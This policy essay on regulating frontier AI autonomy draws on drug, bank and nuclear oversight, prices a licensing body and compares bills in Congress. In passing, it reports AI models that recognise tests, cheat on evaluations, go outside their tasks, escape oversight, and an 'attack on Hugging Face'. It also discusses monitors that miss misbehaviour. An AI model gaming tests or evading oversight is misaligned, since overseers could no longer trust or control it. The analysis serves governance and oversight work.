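The next month, the Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review found that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and that when they did identify weaknesses, they didn't do enough to get them fixed quickly. Barr said supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action", as quoted in *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank* (Zahn, 2023). The San Francisco Standard (2023) reported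 that the review also described a culture in which supervisors were unwilling to be hard on the bank's managers.

Barr partly blamed a change in supervisory policy that lowered standards. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, calls the conclusions about weakened supervision the most interesting and most nebulous in the review. They were also convenient for Barr, because he took office in 2022, after the change. However, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, also found in April 2023 that supervisors had been too slow to escalate their concerns.

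None of the five gaps explains this failure well. The examiners had legal access, good pay and years to act, and they had documented much of the danger, though they underestimated some of it. Staff told the Fed's reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion.

A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, but a bank stays open unless its examiner acts, so the examiner has to build a case while the problem grows. AI evaluators are at best in the examiner's position, because an unfinished check doesn't stop a release, as AISI found with GPT-5.5.

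### Products that change every few weeks

FDA copes with changing products by requiring advance approval for only some changes. In fiscal 2025 it received 75 applications for novel drugs and 3,454 requests to change how companies make existing ones. Just under half of those changes needed approval in advance, and FDA aims to act on them within four months. Companies can make the others without waiting for approval, and FDA aims to review them within six months.

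Four months is far too long for AI. At the rate it released models in the autumn, Google would release ten more in that time. Sorting changes by importance could still work with much shorter deadlines, but somebody has to recognise which ones are minor. The 737 MAX shows how hard that can be, since a small piece of added software turned out to matter more than almost anything else about the aircraft.

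Bank supervision copes better with rapid change. Examiners check whether a bank has sensible limits and whether its staff keep to them, rather than approving each loan. They can make these checks however often the loans change. For AI, the equivalent would be examining how a developer tests, monitors and restricts its agents. This works only if a good process reliably produces a safe agent, which is less certain than it is for loans.

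### Tests that nobody has agreed on

The FDA can demand good evidence because doctors and statisticians broadly agree on what a good trial looks like. Such a trial compares similar groups of patients, measures outcomes chosen in advance, and includes enough people to make a chance result unlikely. There is no equivalent standard for testing AI autonomy, where a choice such as how to count cheating can greatly change the result, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

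Drug regulators didn't begin with settled standards either. In 1962 Congress first required proof that new drugs work, but FDA didn't set out detailed rules for adequate trials until 1970. The requirement gave companies and universities a reason to run better trials. An AI regulator could likewise start with imperfect tests and put the burden of proof on companies. It would then have to refuse many harmless uses or accept weak evidence for some dangerous ones, and companies would press hard for the more lenient approach.

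The objection that a model may recognise a test is harder to answer. A pill works the same way whether or not the FDA is watching. The nearest precedent is probably Volkswagen, which put software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. American authorities exposed the deception in 2015, after university researchers measured the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads.

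Monitoring models in real use could catch a similar difference, but with more risk. A regulator can measure a car's ordinary driving at little risk, but it might first see the real behaviour of an agent that holds passwords to a live system when the agent causes an accident. Regulators could limit the damage by granting access in small steps, much as early drug trials give low doses to a few volunteers.

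### A handful of companies

The FDA collects fees from hundreds of companies, so its budget doesn't depend much on any one of them. If three AI developers supplied 73% of a regulator's income, each would pay about a quarter of its budget. The regulator would lose a large part of its income if one of them moved abroad or merged with a rival, and its staff would know that. Annual fees like the NRC's, which a company owes whatever the regulator decides, reduce the temptation to please the company. The government would still have to promise to cover a sudden shortfall.

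Boeing is the closest parallel. It is the only American maker of large airliners, so its regulator can't reject its main product without damaging a national industry. The FAA did ground the MAX three days after the second crash, but China and the European Union had already done so. Foreign regulators can therefore provide some protection when a domestic regulator is too close to the company it oversees. They could do this for AI only if they had their own secure access, which AISI lacked in September.

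Because there are so few frontier developers, stationing a few inspectors at each would take far fewer people than the NRC needs for its more than 50 sites. Each team could also learn its company's systems thoroughly. But inspectors who see only one company may get used to its habits, so the NRC's practice of rotating them would matter even more.

### Use before sale

A rule that began at release would miss a developer's internal use of its models, but other regulators don't wait until a product is sold. A drug company needs permission to begin testing a new drug on people, years before it can sell the drug. It files its plan with the FDA, may start after 30 days if the agency doesn't object, and must stop if the agency later orders it to. The NRC licenses reactors that their owners will never sell, because the danger comes from operating them.

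So regulating a company's use of its own product is not unusual in law. The usual objection is that companies will move the work abroad. The FDA's latest budget request proposes a less demanding route for some first trials in people, partly because early research has been growing in China and Australia. Moving abroad could be easier in some ways for an AI developer, because sending a model's weights is faster than setting up a clinic. But the developer would need enough chips there to run the model, and the American government could forbid the export of the weights.

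Enforcement is the larger difference. A drug trial needs patients, doctors and an ethics board, any of whom may notice that the company has no permission, and a reactor is hard to hide. An AI developer can start using a new checkpoint the day it saves it, with no outsider involved, and the new model's work looks much like the previous model's. A regulator would learn of it only from the company's records, its employees or inspectors already inside.

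## What binding authority would require and cost

IFP's estimate for the American centre is a good starting point for estimating the cost of a body with binding authority, because IFP explains its method. But the estimate is for an advisory body, and one that had to grant or refuse permission would also need inspectors, lawyers and enough spare staff to meet deadlines.

### What the IFP estimate covers

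IFP prices two versions of the centre. A "limited" version would cost $26 million a year and would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. An "equipped" version would cost $84 million and would carry out all the AI readiness tasks that the Trump administration has assigned to the centre.

IFP estimated how many people the tasks need, partly by talking to members of evaluation organisations and comparing its numbers with AISI's staffing. It priced each person at a salary of $195,200, multiplied by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing them. It added 10% for further overheads. On top of that sum, it added another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for compute:

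total = staff × $351,360 × 1.10 × 1.18

Working backwards from the totals gives the staff and compute that IFP's budgets imply:

| | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $26m | $84m |
| Implied staff | 57 | 184 |
| Implied compute | $1.8m | $5.7m |

IFP's figures for the separate areas of work give a slightly lower headcount. They add up to $52 million, enough for 148 people. Adding one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, as IFP allows, brings the total to between 163 and 173 people and the cost to between $74 million and $79 million. The remaining $5 million to $10 million may be for leadership and briefing staff. These headcounts come from IFP's percentages, not its itemised cost spreadsheet, so they can't be much more exact than "165 to 185 people".

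At $2 per million tokens, $5.7 million would pay for 57 runs of the day-long suite priced earlier, but it wouldn't quite cover the tokens for one test that could rule out a rate above one harmful act per 100,000 hours.

Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations would take $13.7 million, or about 39 people. More of the money would go to developing tests and standards, and $10.2 million to sharing findings and working with industry and other countries. None of these tasks involves issuing permits or defending permit refusals in court.

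### A budget for a body that decides

Suppose Congress created a body to rule only on autonomy and left biological and cyber risks to existing agencies. The body oversees five developers. Each releases 12 models or major updates a year, well below Google's pace this autumn, and four of the 12 need a full review. Each also asks the body ten times a year for permission to give its internal agents more freedom, for example to change training code overnight without a person approving each change.

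A full review takes five people and follows the 30-day schedule set out earlier, with the six days of retesting counted separately. An internal decision requires 3,000 hours of agent work without a harmful act. Checking those hours takes one person about 12 weeks, and the set-up, analysis and written decision take another eight weeks.

| Work | Cases a year | Person-weeks each | Total person-weeks |
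|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of a new model | 20 | 24 | 480 |
| Quick check of a smaller release | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Decision on internal autonomy | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Retest after a fix | 35 | 6 | 210 |
| Technical work on an appeal | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 150 | | 1,910 |

An employee has perhaps 42 working weeks a year after holidays and training, so this work would occupy about 46 people. But cases arrive unevenly, and a team with no slack can never clear a backlog. If caseworkers spend 70% of their time on cases, the body needs 65 caseworkers.

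It also needs 30 people to build and replace tests, 20 inspectors (four at each developer), 15 people for security and live monitoring, and 20 lawyers and hearing officers. With 25 managers and support staff, the total is 175.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 175 staff at $350,000 each, plus 10% overheads | $67.4m |
| Raising 130 technical salaries from $195,200 to $350,000 | $20.1m |
| Tokens, at $2 per million | $6.1m |
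| Human baselines for one new suite of day-long tasks | $0.7m |
| Outside experts, court cases and secure rooms | $8m |
| Total | $102.3m |

This body would cost a little more than AISI does now, and almost exactly what Obernolte says the American centre needs. If the five developers split the bill, each would pay about $20 million, a little over half of what OpenAI spent per day on research and development in early 2025. Hiring staff would be harder than raising the money. The body would need 130 technical staff willing to accept a ban on owning developers' shares, more than the roughly 100 that AISI has built up over three years.

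The total is very sensitive to some of the assumptions:

| Change | Effect on the yearly total |
|---|---|
| Ruling out one harmful act in 10,000 hours instead of 1,000 | +$143m |
| Ten developers instead of five | +$57m |
| Twice as many internal decisions | +$27m |
| Tokens at $10 per million | +$24m |
| Six-week tasks instead of day-long ones | +$14m to +$24m |
| No extra pay for technical staff | −$20m |

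The safety standard affects the cost far more than anything else in the table, including the number of companies. The stricter standard would add $143 million, about four-fifths of it to pay people to read transcripts. It would need about 190 more caseworkers, because each internal decision would involve checking 30,000 hours of agent work. If software let a reviewer cover 60 agent-hours in an hour instead of six, the increase would fall to $27 million, all of it for tokens.

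The budget may still be much too small. Casework occupies 65 of the 175 staff, or 37%, whereas reviewing original applications occupies about 5% of the staff in FDA's prescription drug programme. If those 65 people were the same share of staff as at FDA, the body would have around 1,200 employees. The comparison is harsh because FDA has many other duties, but an AI regulator would also have follow-up work, such as checking that a developer kept the conditions on a three-day run.

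### Ways to divide the work

A government could reduce the burden by giving some of the work to developers, private auditors or software, or by making fewer decisions. Each option leaves the body needing something different:

| Design | What the body would still need |
|---|---|
| Tests everything itself | The full budget above, and secure access to every model |
| Reviews evidence that developers must supply | Experts who can spot a bad test, and the power to repeat it |
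| Places staff inside companies | A few inspectors per developer, and someone outside to decide |
| Licenses private auditors | Enough experts to check the auditors' work |
| Rules on a few dangerous permissions | A short, clear list, and a way to find out when a company crosses it |
| Uses AI tools for part of the work | People to check the tools, and models that the developer doesn't control |

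An oversight body relies least on what companies tell it when it runs every test itself. In October 2025, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a proposal of this type, which would have given the Department of Energy 90 days from the law's passage to start standardised tests, some of them classified, for dangers such as loss of control and "scheming behavior". That might be enough time to connect to the models, but hardly enough to hire 30 people to write the tests.

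The obvious weakness is capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, points out that an approval requirement has force only if the American centre can keep pace with every release. But it also argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The budget above supports this if the number of developers stays near five.

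Requiring developers to supply the evidence, as drug companies do, would cut the illustrative budget by only about $15 million, because the regulator's staff would still have to read the transcripts. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, argued for this requirement in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use.

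Developers could also choose tests that make their models look good, or describe a borderline result as favourably as Anthropic's August report did. The regulator could set the tests in advance and check a random sample of the results. If a developer had misclassified 25 of 500 attempts, a regulator that reread 50 transcripts at random would have a 93% chance of seeing at least one of them. Sampling works well against careless or dishonest reporting, but it doesn't help if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

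Inspectors inside the company would see how its agents behave in ordinary work, which is much better evidence on that point. They may grow too close to the people they supervise, or see a problem and fail to stop it, as bank examiners have. Both risks are smaller if inspectors change companies every year or two and send their findings to a separate panel that has to respond by a fixed date. Twenty inspectors would cost about $11 million a year at the higher pay rate, which makes this one of the cheapest options.

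Private auditors could let the government start with a smaller staff. The Great American AI Act draft would require large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, these auditors would need enough access to check a company's safety framework and would report to the American centre. Developers may start hiring auditors before the bill becomes law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

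An auditor that depends on a company for repeat business has a reason to please it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims rest entirely on the companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies select. That overlooks AISI but fairly describes most private testing. The federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. If the clearinghouse also assigned an auditor to each company, the auditor wouldn't lose its client for writing a harsh report.

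Andrew Freedman, who runs the pro-verification group Fathom, defends the market approach in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He argues that fixed rules can't keep up with AI, but that competing verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" can. However, the Great American AI Act draft would make auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Few firms might become auditors without that immunity, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But an immune auditor that missed something would mainly risk losing its licence, so the government would need enough experts of its own to recognise bad audits.

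Another way to save staff is to limit the body to a few dangerous permissions. Cutting the internal decisions in the budget from 50 to 10 would save about $22 million, and staff could give each remaining case more attention. However, it would be difficult to define which permissions count as dangerous.

Anthropic's draft bill shows how a veto can become too narrow. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay the evaluators, who would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

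The first version of the FRONTIER Act used the same thresholds. But the bill text in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, whereas Anthropic's draft requires an imminent one. That difference could decide many cases about autonomy. An evaluator might show that an agent goes outside its task in one run in five, as Mythos 5 did at AISI, without being able to say that a billion-dollar accident is imminent.

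*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic told Politico that the bill contains sensible policies the company has advocated since June.

A narrow veto would work better if it depended on what the developer asked permission to do, because a regulator can check that without predicting a disaster. The veto could cover letting an agent change its own training code, copy model weights, or work for more than a day with passwords to a live system. Companies would then try to stay just under the limits, for instance by splitting a three-day run into four shorter ones, so the rule would have to count linked runs as one.

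AI tools could save more than any of these arrangements because reading transcripts is expensive. But they make mistakes, as AISI's automated graders did when they flagged sabotage that hadn't happened. Missed cases are more worrying than false alarms because no person reviews a transcript that the software has marked as clean.

A regulator could estimate how much misbehaviour its transcript-screening software misses by planting transcripts with known misbehaviour. If the software caught 95 of 100, the regulator would have a rough estimate of the miss rate, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour it had planted. The regulator should also avoid using a developer's model to judge that developer's agents. A rival's model might still miss the same things, so people would have to keep reading a random sample of the transcripts the software had cleared.

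These designs are easy to combine. A body could require developers to supply most of the evidence, station inspectors inside the companies to check it, use software to search the transcripts, and save its own tests for the riskiest permissions.

### When the body runs out of time

Even a well-funded body will sometimes miss a deadline, so the law has to settle what happens then. In the budget above, the 65 caseworkers make 13 teams of five, and an average case takes a team about two and a half weeks. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that cases arrive at random and vary widely in length, shows how waiting times depend on the number of teams:

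| Teams | Share of time spent on cases | Average wait before a case starts |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 70% | Half a working day |
| 11 | 83% | 3 working days |
| 10 | 91% | 2 weeks |
| 9 | More than 100% | Grows without limit |

Losing three of the 13 teams would therefore increase the wait from almost nothing to two weeks, and losing a fourth would create a permanent backlog. Losses on this scale are possible, since the FDA's human drugs programme lost 14% of its staff in a year. Real waits would probably be longer than the formula's estimate, because competitors often release models at about the same time.

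If a developer can't proceed until the regulator approves, an overworked regulator delays harmless uses along with dangerous ones. The developer, its customers and its allies in Congress can blame the regulator for the delay, but nobody can identify the accidents a delay prevented, so the regulator will feel strong pressure to approve cases quickly. It may also lower its standard without admitting it, for example by reading 30 transcripts where it used to read 100.

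If the body's silence counts as approval, the developer can go ahead once the deadline has passed. A staff shortage then causes no visible delay, so Congress has little reason to fix it. Developers could also submit a dozen requests the week before Christmas, knowing the body couldn't examine them all, and the unexamined agents would then run with official permission.

Suppose the body receives 150 requests in a year but can examine only 100, and a proper examination would find one request in 25 to be dangerous. The 50 unexamined requests would include about two dangerous ones and 48 harmless ones. Unexamined requests should be approved by default only if one dangerous approval would do less harm than 24 needless delays.

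That may well be true of an agent that sorts customer emails and can't send any, but it is very unlikely to be true of one that can rewrite its developer's monitoring software. The default should therefore depend on how much damage the agent could do and how easily people could undo it. A small extension of an existing permission could take effect after ten working days without a response, while access to live systems or training code would need explicit approval.

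The body could also grant a provisional permission when its review runs late. A developer that asked for three-day runs might get eight-hour runs, with a person reviewing the work after each one. This eases the pressure on both the developer and the body, and the shorter runs give the body more evidence. Provisional permissions should expire, because otherwise nobody has much reason to finish the review.

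In current practice, silence effectively counts as approval, as the release of GPT-5.5 showed. Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, said in The Star that the speed of the technology compared with governments kept her up at night.

### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, American lawmakers had three serious bills on frontier AI before them. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

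| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval before release | Not in every case, but the government can block a model | Always | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
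| Binding federal safety standards | No | Licensing conditions | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act fits the problem of autonomy best. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which is often when agents first get substantial freedom. The regulator could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

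The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Without that liability, a developer whose approved agent attacked a stranger's computer could use the regulator's permission as an excuse. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about the framework it reviewed, where liability for severe harm would give the other duties consequences.

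Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double five times in those 18 months, from 27 hours to about 860, or more than 21 working weeks. Tests written when the bill passed would then be far too easy by the time the regulator could require them.

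Eighteen months is a reasonable time to hire 130 technical staff, given vetting and civil-service rules. Congress could shorten the wait by funding recruitment and test development before it passes the rest of the legislation. In the meantime, the emergency power would put the regulator in much the same position as a bank examiner.

The new bills are much clearer about powers than about funding. Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions neither budgets nor staff numbers. The older Great American AI Act draft was more specific about funding. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let the American centre charge fees to auditors and large developers. The centre could also pay critical technical experts above the ordinary federal scale.

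Those provisions would pay for nearly all of the illustrative budget and do much to solve the recruitment problem. But the centre would still need an annual appropriation unless the fees covered its costs. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's main provisions on frontier oversight as the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with four cosponsors from both parties. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised version.

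A narrower proposal would give the government information about internal autonomy but no power over it. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the American centre track how well AI systems research and develop their successors. That needs far fewer people than licensing, and it could supply evidence for later rules. The monitoring's value would depend on what developers had to hand over, because much of the best evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic came from internal data.

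### The case for binding rules

In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for enforceable government safety standards. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition argues that voluntary transparency measures will "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and cites the summer's incidents of models escaping oversight. Access can also depend on a foreign government, as AISI's 17 days without new models show.

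American officials already block models, but they have no settled rules for doing so. This year the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. The American centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that the evaluation had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders with access to the president.

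This weakens the argument that binding authority would be a drastic new step. A statute could require officials to publish a standard, consider the test results and give reasons that a court could review. A company would also know in advance what it had to show.

Some supporters expect rules to speed up adoption. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lieu, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", arguing that companies able to stop their agents could sell them into higher-stakes markets. That is plausible for banks and hospitals, which need to know that an agent will stop when told to. It is less persuasive for a developer's internal research, where no customer is asking for a way to stop the agent.

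In Britain, the governing Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie thinks, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, that the promise relied heavily on abilities that were hypothetical at the time but that models such as Mythos have since made real. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a House of Commons committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

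### The case against

A British minister asked a similar question replied that existing regulations already apply to AI at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief. This approach leaves decisions to regulators who know the setting. A medical regulator is better placed than an AI institute to judge what an agent may do in a hospital. But no such regulator oversees agents that rewrite their developer's training code, so the approach does not cover the kind of autonomy that outsiders find hardest to see.

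Others object that the science is too immature for binding limits. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a time horizon can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating, so a fixed limit on it would be hard to defend in court. Limits on access and reversibility would be easier to defend. For example, engineers can check an agent's permissions to see whether it can delete the only copy of a database, without agreeing on how capable the model is.

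Someone has to decide despite the uncertainty. A developer that lets an agent run unsupervised for three days makes the same judgement an outside body would, on similarly weak evidence, and it profits if the run goes well. The outside body could also be wrong, but it would have less reason to be optimistic.

The danger of political misuse is harder to address, at least in the United States. The White House already intervenes in the American centre's staffing and work, and it could use a permit system to favour one developer and punish another. If an unanswered application counted as a refusal, it could block a developer by delaying its application, without falsifying a test.

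Congress could reduce this danger by giving the director a fixed term, publishing the queue and its deadlines, and letting companies appeal to a court. It could also involve the states, as the Great American AI Act draft does by letting state attorneys general receive the auditors' confidential reports and share in enforcement. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says this is meant to ensure that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". States could act if the federal government ignored a violation, but they couldn't easily help a company whose permit it had withheld for political reasons.

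It also matters which part of government houses the regulator. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the American centre out of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth, and into a department such as Energy, State or War. Energy has classified facilities and experience with dangerous technology, but any department that wanted to use the models would also have a conflict of interest. An independent agency would avoid both problems but take longer to build.

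Binding authority could also spoil the cooperation that makes today's evaluators useful. AISI finds weaknesses partly because developers give it models with fewer safeguards and discuss early results with it. A company would be more guarded if the same staff could later refuse it a permit based on what they had learned. Governments could keep AISI or METR as advisers and give a separate body the power to refuse permits, much as aviation accident investigators are separate from aviation regulators. But the two bodies would then compete for the same small group of experts.
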